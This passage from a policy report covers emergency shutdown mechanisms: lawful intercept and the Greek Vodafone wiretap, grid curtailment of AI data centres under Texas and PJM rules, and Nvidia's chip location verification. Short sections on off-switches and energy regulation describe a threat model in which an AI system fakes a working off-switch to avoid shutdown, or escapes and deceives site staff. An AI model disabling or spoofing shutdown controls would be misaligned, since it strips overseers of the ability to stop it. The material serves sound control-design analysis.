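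The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires US carriers to be able to intercept a customer's communications, identify who is calling whom, and deliver both to the government without the customer noticing. Congress passed it because new technology was making phones harder to tap. The police can't dictate how a carrier designs its equipment, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard complies with the law. Congress authorised $500 million towards upgrading older equipment. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband and many internet phone services.

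CALEA also requires both lawful authorisation and action by one of the carrier's own employees for a wiretap on the carrier's premises. The police can therefore order a tap but should not be able to switch it on themselves.

### Greece: a function the operator hadn't bought

In early 2003, Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, upgraded its Ericsson switches. The new release included the software that copies calls. Vodafone had not bought the optional management program, perhaps because the Greek decree on interception procedures did not take effect until March 2005. Its switches could tap phones, but the company had no list of court orders to compare with the taps that were running.

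Days before the Athens Olympics opened in August 2004, intruders installed hidden software that activated the wiretapping function, which sent copies of calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones. The intruders targeted 106 users, according to The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, several ministers, senior military officers, journalists and an employee of the American embassy.

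Vodafone discovered the taps after the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005 and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch reported the failures automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. In February, a routine upgrade erased the intruders' software from one switch without anyone noticing. On 4 March, Ericsson told Vodafone that there was unauthorised software on its network. The taps had been running for almost seven months.

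The missing management program explains much of this, but Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that the two companies already had enough information to discover the taps much sooner. For example, an analysis of call records might have shown that calls to the prepaid phones coincided with calls on the tapped ones. Phone companies already did this kind of analysis for marketing.

Ericsson did mention the function to Vodafone in the letter accompanying the upgrade. But Vodafone did not use the function, so its staff had little reason to check on it, unlike people who keep their belongings in a Finnish shelter.

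### Lost evidence and large fines

Vodafone's chief executive ordered staff to remove the software on 8 March and told the government two days later. This quick removal probably deprived investigators of their best chance to locate the prepaid phones. But those phones had made no calls since 4 March, so the intruders may already have known that Ericsson had detected them.

Other evidence was lost through routine disposal of records. The switches kept transaction logs for only five days to leave space for billing data. That July, Vodafone wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitor books under its retention policy. Costas Tsalikidis, the company's head of network planning, had died on 9 March, apparently by suicide. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Greece had not adequately investigated his death, and no one has established whether he had any part in the tapping.

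In December 2006, the Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. It blamed the company for failing to protect its network, obstructing the investigation and failing to report the software, according to EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine*. Vodafone rejected the findings and said it would appeal. In September 2007, the authority fined Ericsson €7.36 million, according to The Register's *Ericsson fined over Olympic phone tap scandal* (2007). The telecoms regulator fined Vodafone another €19 million that October.

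Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that scapegoating the operator encourages companies to hide such incidents. The concern is reasonable, but Vodafone's fine was partly for failing to report this one.

In 2015, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American intelligence officer who had worked at the embassy in Athens. That year, The Intercept quoted a former American official as saying that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had set up the taps with Greek consent to protect the Olympics, and then left them running. If that is true, the Greek government did not make sure that the tapping it had allowed stopped when the Games ended.

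### Salt Typhoon: what officials confirmed

In autumn 2024, news emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into American phone and internet companies. It infiltrated at least eight of them in a campaign that affected dozens of countries, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). However, Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) cited a Politico report that the campaign had probably affected up to 80 companies.

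In a joint statement, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records. The hackers had also compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. The last of these could be especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because China might learn from a list of tapped phones which of its spies the FBI had discovered.

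Officials told The Record in December 2024 that the wiretap systems were "one of several targets", correcting some early press reports that the hackers were focused on them. In Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official confirmed that the hackers had accessed the systems carriers use to comply with CALEA. At two companies, they had been elsewhere in the network first.

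These statements do not establish whether the hackers used the wiretap function to listen to calls, as the intruders did in Greece, or accessed them another way. The FBI would not say whether the hackers had accessed classified material, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In December 2024, officials could not say when carriers would finish removing the hackers. Almost two years later, federal officials were still calling the group a threat, Starks (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*.

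Intruders can also reach wiretap information after a carrier has handed it to the authorities, when the carrier's own security no longer protects it. On 17 February 2026, the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The network was unclassified but held sensitive information from investigations, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026). Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the bureau later classed the breach as a "major incident".

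### The argument over who must secure the network

In January 2025, days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to protect their networks from illegal interception by anyone. Carriers would probably have to take basic precautions throughout the company, such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. The FCC reasoned that a well-protected switch is still vulnerable if an intruder can reach it from a less secure part of the network. The FBI's findings at the two companies support that reasoning.

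Under new leadership, the FCC voted 2–1 in November 2025 to rescind the ruling. It said CALEA requires carriers to allow lawful wiretaps in one part of their networks but does not regulate how they manage the rest. It also cited improvements carriers had voluntarily agreed to make, including faster fixes and tighter access controls. Three industry associations said in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that the decision would let companies respond faster to threats.

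Gomez (2025) argued in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the attack had shown "how few incentives exist" to make companies fix such weaknesses. This problem exists whichever reading of the law is correct, because carriers pay for security while much of the harm from a breach falls on the people whose calls and records the intruders take.

In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would leave security largely voluntary. Carriers, suppliers, experts and government agencies would have 18 months to write best practices, and companies could choose to have independent assessors certify them. Cruz argued that rigid federal rules quickly become outdated. The bill might help carriers that want to improve but don't know how, though it would do less about a carrier that has decided security isn't worth the money.

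### Can access be reserved for the authorities?

After the Salt Typhoon attack, American officials advised people to use encrypted calls and messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end hold the keys, so an intruder in the phone network can't read what passes through it. The police can't either, and CALEA doesn't require a carrier to decrypt messages if it has no key. Law enforcement agencies have therefore asked for *exceptional access*, a way to read encrypted data when they have legal authority to do so.

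In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and thirteen other security experts argue that nobody can provide such access safely. A system can check the credentials on a request, but not whether the person using them is honest. The paper cites the Greek case and one from Italy, where insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the tapping of about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

Many services delete the key to a conversation once it is over, so that an intruder who steals today's key can't read last month's messages. Giving police exceptional access to old messages would require somebody to keep those keys, and the stored keys would attract thieves. The extra software would be complicated, and Abelson and colleagues expect it to introduce flaws that are hard to detect. Susan Landau, one of those colleagues, has written that the NSA tested switches built to comply with CALEA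 and found security problems in every one.

Companies would also have to decide which governments to obey. A messaging service that gives American police access will find it hard to refuse the same access to countries where police use it against journalists.

James Comey, then the FBI's director, said he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, and that without access investigators would lose evidence against terrorists and child abusers. In a 2019 speech, Attorney General William Barr argued that no system is perfectly secure, so a small increase in risk should be weighed against the crimes that access would help to solve. He said that companies already hold keys for sending software updates, and that he knew of no case in which someone had defeated encryption by stealing them.

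Barr was right to ask how large the added risk is, but the comparison with software updates became less convincing in 2020, when Russian hackers slipped malicious code into updates from the American software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded them. Abelson and colleagues also point out that police made similar predictions of "going dark" in the 1990s but later gained access to far more data than before. That weakens the prediction, though the additional data doesn't help an investigator whose evidence is on one locked phone.

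The known cases don't show how often intruders capture these functions. They are few, but an illegal tap that works well stays secret, and the Greek one was discovered only because of a bug. Even without CALEA, carriers might have been vulnerable to Salt Typhoon, since they would have kept call records for billing anyway.

### Safeguards

One safeguard is to require separate approvals, as CALEA does by involving a carrier employee. This should stop a police officer from tapping a phone alone, and it makes a forged court order less useful. It does little against intruders who control the switch, as they did in Greece, because they can start a tap without asking anyone. Equipment that an intruder in the switch can't control therefore has to enforce at least one approval.

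Another safeguard is a tamper-evident log. The system gives each entry a short digital fingerprint, computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint *n* = *H*(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*)

*H* is a hash function, which produces a completely different result if its input changes even slightly. If someone alters entry 50 in a log of 1,000 entries, every fingerprint from the 50th onwards changes. A regulator who has a copy of the latest fingerprint can then tell that someone has rewritten the log.

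This method protects only what the system records, and the Greek intruders kept their taps out of the usual records. Prevelakis and Spinellis therefore suggest a separate monitoring computer that runs its own software. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reports that the security researcher Steven Bellovin also stressed logging and proper procedures after the Greek case.

The simplest safeguard is to remove functions that nobody uses. The Greek intruders wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code even with the tapping function already in place. Without it they would have had to write more, which would have made their task harder, though perhaps not impossible. But emergency functions can't be removed, because they have to be in place before the emergency. The owner can at least keep a list of them and make someone responsible for each one.

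### When the function can only stop a machine

An intruder who captured a function that could stop a data centre's AI chips, but could not copy or reveal any data, would learn no secrets from it. The owner would also notice its misuse almost at once, whereas the Greek taps ran for months. The owner could usually restart the machines, but nobody can make a stolen conversation secret again. The harm could still be serious if hospitals depended on those machines, or if the intruder found a way to prevent a restart.

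A stop function is also easier to supervise than a wiretap because it doesn't have to be secret. A wiretap has to be hidden from the suspect, so few people can watch how the police use it. An order to stop a data centre could set off an alarm and appear immediately in a log that several organisations can read. The function could be simpler too, since it needs to accept only one command, but that advantage is lost if the connection that carries the command can also install new software.

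The problem of stolen credentials remains and may be worse. The Greek intruders targeted about 100 phones, but someone with the credentials for a stop function might halt every machine it covers at once. A company with data centres in several countries might also still have to choose which government to obey, if one orders it to stop and another orders it to keep running.

An intruder can also disable a stop function without its operators noticing. In Greece, the intruders' software made the telephone switches look unaltered to the people who maintained them. Similar software could make a disabled off-switch appear to work, and an AI system trying to avoid being shut down would have a reason to install it. The surest way to check an off-switch is to use it on some of the machines from time to time, which costs money but also gives staff practice in restarting them.

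Finally, operators need a way to tell when to use the function. OpenAI uses a monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning, which may contain confidential information from the people they work for. Anyone who captured such a monitor could spy on those people, as the Greek intruders spied on ministers. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the monitor and the off-switch on separate systems with different credentials, so that an intruder who captures one does not automatically get the other.

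## Emergency power cuts to AI data centres

Intruders or a hostile AI system might disable an off-switch that depends on software, but no chip runs without electricity. Grid operators already order some large customers to stop drawing power during a shortage, and Texas law now requires equipment for this at many new data centres. *Curtailment* is the industry's term for an ordered or agreed reduction in the electricity a customer draws from the grid. Curtailment may not stop an AI system, because the grid operator only needs the data centre off the grid, and its chips can keep running using another power source.

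### Why grid operators cut customers off

A power grid stores little electricity, so power stations have to produce as much as customers are using at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency drops below its normal level, which in North America is 60 hertz (cycles per second). If the frequency stays too low, power stations disconnect themselves to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse. Operators try to prevent this by calling on reserves and paying some customers to use less. As a last resort, they disconnect customers without asking, a step engineers call *load shedding*.

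The Texas power grid came close to complete collapse during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. Its frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, more power stations would have begun to disconnect. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, ordered up to 20,000 megawatts (MW) of load shedding. Millions of households lost power and at least 246 people died, while some industrial sites kept power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

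ERCOT's rule of thumb is that one megawatt supplies about 250 Texas homes at peak demand. A 500 MW data centre uses as much power as 125,000 homes, and a utility can disconnect it with a few switches. Data centres are also the main reason demand is expected to grow. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites an ERCOT estimate of 130 to 150 gigawatts of extra demand by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 gigawatts in 2024. Much of this demand may never appear, because developers often apply to connect the same project in several places.

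### What Texas law requires

Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) contains three ways of reducing demand from large customers, each with its own conditions:

| Measure | Whom it covers | When ERCOT can use it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cut-off | Customers on high-voltage transmission lines, connected after 31 December 2025 | During load shedding | No minimum |
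| Order to use backup power or curtail | New or expanded sites above 75 MW, with backup for at least half their demand | After using nearly all the services it can buy | "Reasonable notice" |
| Paid reductions | Customers of at least 75 MW that volunteer | Before an expected emergency | At least 24 hours |

Press accounts often confuse the first measure, the compulsory cut-off, with the third, the voluntary programme. Inside Climate News reported that data-centre developers had lobbied for 24 hours' notice before ERCOT could turn off their grid power. The law requires that notice only for customers in the voluntary programme, who are paid for agreeing to reduce demand. Utility Dive correctly described the two measures as separate. The compulsory cut-off can come with almost no warning, so a company that confused them might wrongly expect a day to prepare.

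The 75 MW threshold also causes confusion. It applies to the law's connection standards and to the paid programme, but the section on compulsory cut-offs doesn't mention it. The state regulator can lower the threshold for the connection standards.

The law requires the local utility to work out a procedure and install any necessary equipment before it connects the customer. In an emergency, ERCOT orders the reduction and the utility carries it out, after consulting the customer if feasible. Inside Climate News called the cut-off a "kill switch" that ERCOT can operate remotely, but the law is less specific.

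### Thirty minutes to disconnect

The Public Utility Commission of Texas has set stricter terms for data centres that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. These data centres can use the plant's output before it reaches anyone else. They must be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, and they aren't compensated for doing so. They also can't join ERCOT's paid programmes or count generation elsewhere towards their obligation, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026).

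The commission first applied these rules in July 2026, to a 260 MW AI data centre that the developer Crusoe planned with Google beside a 265.5 MW wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. A neighbouring Crusoe data centre on the same connection already had to shed 265.5 MW in an emergency. The companies objected that a second obligation counted the same wind farm twice, since the two data centres would have to shed 525.5 MW between them. The commission replied that if only the first data centre stopped, the second would use the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the grid. ERCOT worried more broadly that developers could pair an enormous data centre with a small generator and exempt most of its demand from emergency cuts.

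Crusoe also argued that shutting down in 30 minutes could damage hardware across its server clusters and cause data loss. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. The companies did win at least 60 minutes' warning "when practicable". Developers regularly save copies of a model during training in case hardware fails, so half an hour should be enough to preserve most of the work. The risk to hardware is harder to judge without test results, but it would make officials more hesitant to order a shutdown on weak evidence.

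Like the airlines in the reserve fleet, the company accepts an emergency obligation in return for an everyday benefit, grid power. Large customers seeking more than 233 GW were waiting for ERCOT's approval, so a quick connection is valuable. But data-centre companies can instead generate their own electricity. The wider site beside the wind farm includes 933 MW of gas turbines that will not connect to the grid. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule could encourage more companies to build independent power systems, which ERCOT could not control.

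### PJM's rejected plan

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. On 13 August 2026, it asked federal regulators to approve a plan under which new data centres would lose grid power before other customers. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) covered new customers using 50 MW or more that had not brought enough new generation to meet their demand.

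In a shortage, PJM would have told each affected area to reduce demand in proportion to its share of these customers. States and local utilities would then have chosen who had to cut back, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*. PJM would have ordered these cuts before calling on the customers it pays to reduce demand in emergencies.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October. It found that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC allowed changes to how PJM tracks large customers, Breslin reported in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (2026). The decision leaves emergency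 cuts largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

On 16 November, PJM filed a new proposal to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. As of early December, FERC had not approved any version of PJM's plan to curtail new data centres first.

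PJM can also ask the federal government to use its emergency powers over electricity. PJM (2026) requested an order that would let utilities disconnect data centres, which would then switch automatically to backup generation. PJM would take this step after trying almost everything else but before cutting off ordinary customers. The government had granted PJM similar authority on some of the hottest and coldest days of recent years. News From The States reported that, as of about August 2026, PJM had never needed to use it.

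### Why the chips keep running

Data-centre owners spend heavily to keep power failures from interrupting their customers' work. Batteries take over at once and carry the load until generators start, usually within a minute or so. By default, therefore, these sites keep running when they lose grid power. PJM's emergency request relies on this, and Senate Bill 6 lets customers with enough backup power choose between using it and cutting their demand.

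Consider a campus that draws 1,000 MW and has generators for 80 percent of its load. In an emergency, the utility disconnects it. The grid no longer has to supply the 1,000 MW, but the generators provide 800 MW, so the campus loses only 200 MW of computing. (This assumes that the power used for cooling falls in step with the power used by the chips.) In general:

computing lost = load × (1 − share covered by backup)

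| Share covered by backup | Relief to the grid | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 50% | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |
| 80% | 1,000 MW | 200 MW |
| 100% | 1,000 MW | None |

A grid operator benefits equally in all four cases, but someone trying to stop a dangerous AI system succeeds only in the first. With partial backup, the company chooses which work to drop, and it would presumably keep its most valuable model running, which might be the one officials were worried about.

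Many data centres store enough diesel to run their backup generators for a day or two, though deliveries can extend that. Air-quality rules also limit how long generators may run, and Senate Bill 6 does not override those rules. Some sites built for AI training have less backup than an ordinary data centre, because a training run can resume later from a saved copy. A grid cut-off would stop much more of the computing at those sites.

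To stop the chips reliably, an order would have to cover the generators and batteries as well as the grid connection. Many data centres have manual controls that can cut all power to a computer room, as firefighters might need, but someone on site has to operate them. Officials would also need a different legal basis, because the Texas measures apply when electricity is short or soon will be, and a dangerous AI system can run when electricity is plentiful.

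Even a complete power cut leaves the model stored on the site's disks and does not affect copies elsewhere, which may need only a few chips to run. Power cuts are therefore best suited to stopping a large training run at a known site. A false activation would also do the least harm in that case, because the company could restart the run from its last saved copy.

### When too much demand disappears at once

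A sudden drop in demand can also destabilise a grid. When demand falls below supply, generators speed up, and the frequency and voltage rise. If they rise too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which can turn the surplus into a shortage within seconds.

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in less than a minute and a half. Protective equipment switched about 60 data centres to backup power, which removed roughly 1,500 MW of demand from the grid almost at once. Nobody had ordered the disconnection, and grid operators had not expected it. The grid's frequency rose only slightly, but its voltage rose enough that operators had to take equipment out of service to lower it. Many of the data centres stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand.

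The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the event and issued an alert in May 2026 about the risks from large computing sites. As these sites get bigger, a similar fault could remove much more demand.

ERCOT has calculated that the Texas grid can safely lose only about 2,600 MW of demand at once. If the state wanted to disconnect 12,000 MW of data centres, utilities would have to do it in at least five steps, pausing between steps while power stations reduced their output. With five steps and ten-minute pauses, the last group of data centres would keep drawing power for 40 minutes after the first group had stopped.

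The limit applies however the demand disappears. Moving data centres to backup generators removes their full load from the grid, even though they keep computing. Off-switches in software or chips could cause the same problem, since an idle chip uses much less power than a busy one. A government that planned to halt every large AI model in a region at once would therefore need to involve the grid operator. It would also have to stagger the restart, because a sudden return of demand could cause a shortage.

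An intruder would skip the pauses that a legitimate shutdown needs between disconnections. Cutting off three campuses of 1,000 MW each would exceed the limit on how much demand the Texas grid can lose at once, whereas an attack through household smart meters would have to reach a very large number of homes. Utilities could reduce the danger by installing equipment that prevents too much demand from being disconnected at once. The resulting delay would matter little, because a legitimate shutdown on a single grid already has to be gradual.

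### Slowing AI work on request

A data centre can also use less power by doing less work. The American company Emerald AI makes software that does this automatically. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the software on 256 AI chips running a mixture of typical AI jobs in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona.

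The researchers sorted the jobs by how much delay their users could tolerate. When the local grid was under strain, the software slowed or paused the flexible jobs and protected the urgent ones. The cluster used 25 percent less power for three hours without new hardware or batteries, and the jobs still met their performance standards. Emerald AI and its partners ran another trial in London over five days in December 2025, using 96 newer chips, and reported cutting power use by up to 40 percent.

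These results show that AI computing can be flexible in its power use, at least on a small scale. A large campus has hundreds of thousands of chips, and a single training run may use most of them at once, so its operator has fewer small jobs to rearrange. Emerald AI had an interest in a good result because it sells the software, and its employees helped write the paper.

Companies have a commercial reason to offer this flexibility, because utilities can connect them sooner if they agree to use less power during the few hours a year when it is scarce. Google has agreements with several American utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to 1,000 MW in total. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, can require cryptocurrency miners to cut demand to 5 percent of their recent peak, with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

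In an AI emergency, such software can slow a data centre smoothly, without shocking the grid or damaging hardware. If several developers agreed to slow their training, it could also help them do so in stages. But the software is designed to save power while losing as little useful work as possible, and a 25 percent reduction in power still leaves most of the computing in place. The data centre's operator also decides which jobs count as urgent. To limit a dangerous model, someone else would have to make that decision, or at least check it.

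### Using energy regulation to make AI safer

A 2026 proposal would make control of the electricity supply one of several safeguards against dangerous AI. A company can copy a model in minutes, but a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, cooling and usually a grid connection. Governments already regulate most of these, which gives them several chances to attach conditions.

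The first opportunity comes when a company applies for power. It could be required to disclose who owns the site, who will use it, whether they will train or run the most advanced AI models there, and what backup generation it has. Utilities often wait for a building inspector's approval before turning on the power. They could likewise wait for approval from an AI safety authority, so they wouldn't have to judge whether a model was safe themselves. Companies that satisfied the authority might get a faster connection, more capacity or permission to install backup generators.

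Regulators already use parts of this approach for other reasons. Hydro-Québec asks customers whether they will use electricity for cryptocurrency mining, and can charge them more for the connection if they later start mining without having disclosed it. Singapore allocates new data-centre capacity to companies that meet public goals such as using greener energy. In August 2026, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect in Texas, covering their owners, funding, and plans for power and water. Regulators could easily add a question about advanced AI, but checking the answer would require access to the company's records or site.

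The proposal would also let authorities cut power to specific AI sites in a declared emergency, subject to clear triggers, a standard of evidence, time limits and a review afterwards. The measure would be of little use unless it also covered backup generators. The shutdown controls could also be attacked. In 2017, hackers attacked a safety system designed to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant if conditions became dangerous.

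This extra layer would help most if an AI system had escaped its developers' control but still depended on a few large sites. Even after taking over the software, the system would need to secure electricity, cooling and fuel, and perhaps persuade or deceive the people who look after them, which would give humans more chances to notice. The extra layer would help much less against a system that could run on rented computers in many countries.

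The most obvious gap is data centres with off-grid power, which companies are already building in Texas. A government could extend the rules to private generators and fuel supplies, but it would need new laws, because the utility would have no connection to withhold. FERC's rejection of PJM's plan suggests that this could be difficult in the United States. Regulators disagreed about who could order curtailment even when the goal was to prevent blackouts, which is the grid operator's normal job.

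Companies can also move to another country. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and many miners moved to the United States and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan then cut off electricity to miners in January 2022, when its grid was short of power. That month, Cambridge researchers estimated that about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining was still taking place in China, much of it presumably in secret. A large AI training run would be harder to hide because it usually needs many chips close together with fast connections between them. But a ban in one country would still give developers a reason to move their chips abroad or build their next site in another country.

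Shutting down a data centre because of an AI system may also affect people who have nothing to do with that system. According to Inside Climate News, the industry worries that cut-offs under Senate Bill 6 could affect sites that serve hospitals, emergency services and banks. Texas exempts some industrial customers from compulsory cut-offs if losing power would endanger life at their own site. A data centre that stores a hospital's records might not qualify, because the danger would be at the hospital. A cloud company could put essential services in separate buildings with their own power supply, so that a utility could disconnect the rest. This is much easier to arrange before construction, and the company may not know what all its customers use its computers for.

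## Nvidia's monitoring software and the tracking of AI chips

A government can't cut the power to a dangerous AI system unless it knows where the system's chips are. A data center campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is easy to notice, but smugglers have moved large numbers of AI chips to places the American authorities don't know about. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, offers software that helps customers keep their chips in working order. It now plans to require some of those customers to use the software to prove where their chips are.

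### From maintenance tool to export control

A company with tens of thousands of chips at several sites needs to know which ones are overheating, failing or running outdated software. In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service for this, now called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on its servers to report power use, workload, temperature and errors. Nvidia said the program only sends readings and can't change how a chip runs. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the service is free and open source.

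The program also lists which chips are present and checks their integrity. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence estimates where the chips are by combining this information with the time messages take to travel to and from the servers.

Nvidia first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces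 export controls.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time. That was at most a few percent of the world's AI compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the total. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing. Nvidia also didn't say whether BIS would get location data outside an audit.

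The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* gives an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia often doesn't sell directly to the final user, so a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom could divert it. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says that a shell company typically imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips.

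American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate is useful only until somebody finds it or unpacks the crate, but software can keep checking a chip after installation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. The company announced the new requirement the day before he was due to begin appearing before Congress (ABC News, *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance*, 2026). That week, he told senators he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China.

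### Renting a chip instead of smuggling it

A Chinese company can rent an AI chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling one. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on this *remote access*. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the rule bars China from renting large quantities of AI chips that it isn't allowed to buy. The rule also requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rules worldwide.

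The licence requirement gives cloud companies a reason to accept Fleet Intelligence. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. In the model at the start of the report, easier approval acts like the subsidy *s*, though it costs taxpayers almost nothing. Texas offers data centres a similar deal on grid connections.

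However, Fleet Intelligence's location checks can't enforce the ban on renting. The United States is investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to McGuire. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company. Any of those chips that stayed in a Southeast Asian data centre would have passed a location check, whoever was using them.

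Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection to tracking in general, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason to check cloud companies' customers as well, but it doesn't make location useless. Malaysian inspectors can still reach chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the cloud company can cut off a tenant, but neither is possible once the chips are in China.

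### How reply times locate a chip

*Location verification* means checking where a chip is. The most promising method relies on the fact that a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal had at most *t*/2 milliseconds to reach the chip, so:

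maximum distance = 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* kilometres

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. For a server in Singapore, the results would be:

| Round trip | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore, or nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | As far away as Jakarta, but not in China |
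| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Possibly on the Chinese island of Hainan |

A fast reply proves that the chip is not far away, but a slow one proves very little, because cables take detours and busy networks delay messages. Even a chip in the next building can take 20 milliseconds to answer. Checking several times and keeping the fastest reply helps.

Radio signals can exceed the fibre limit because they travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A smuggler who built a chain of radio relays could therefore answer in 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 kilometres away, which is still not far enough to reach China from Singapore.

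The trusted servers have to be fairly close to the chips. *AI compute governance*, an online proposal for verifying chip locations, gives an example in which replies must arrive within 6 milliseconds and an ordinary network takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre. The server then has to be within 100 kilometres of the chip, or honest owners will fail the test. Using several servers narrows down the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News, so the method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

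Satellite positioning is more precise than reply times, but its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that reply times would be much harder to fake and still precise enough to help enforce export controls.

### Why the chip has to sign its reply

Timing shows that a device near the server replied, but not which device. A smuggler could send a chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to reply in its place.

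*Attestation* closes this gap by having a device cryptographically sign a statement about its identity or the software it runs. The server sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside. The cheap computer can't sign because it doesn't have the key. It could forward the number to the real chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, but the round trip by fibre would add at least 26 milliseconds.

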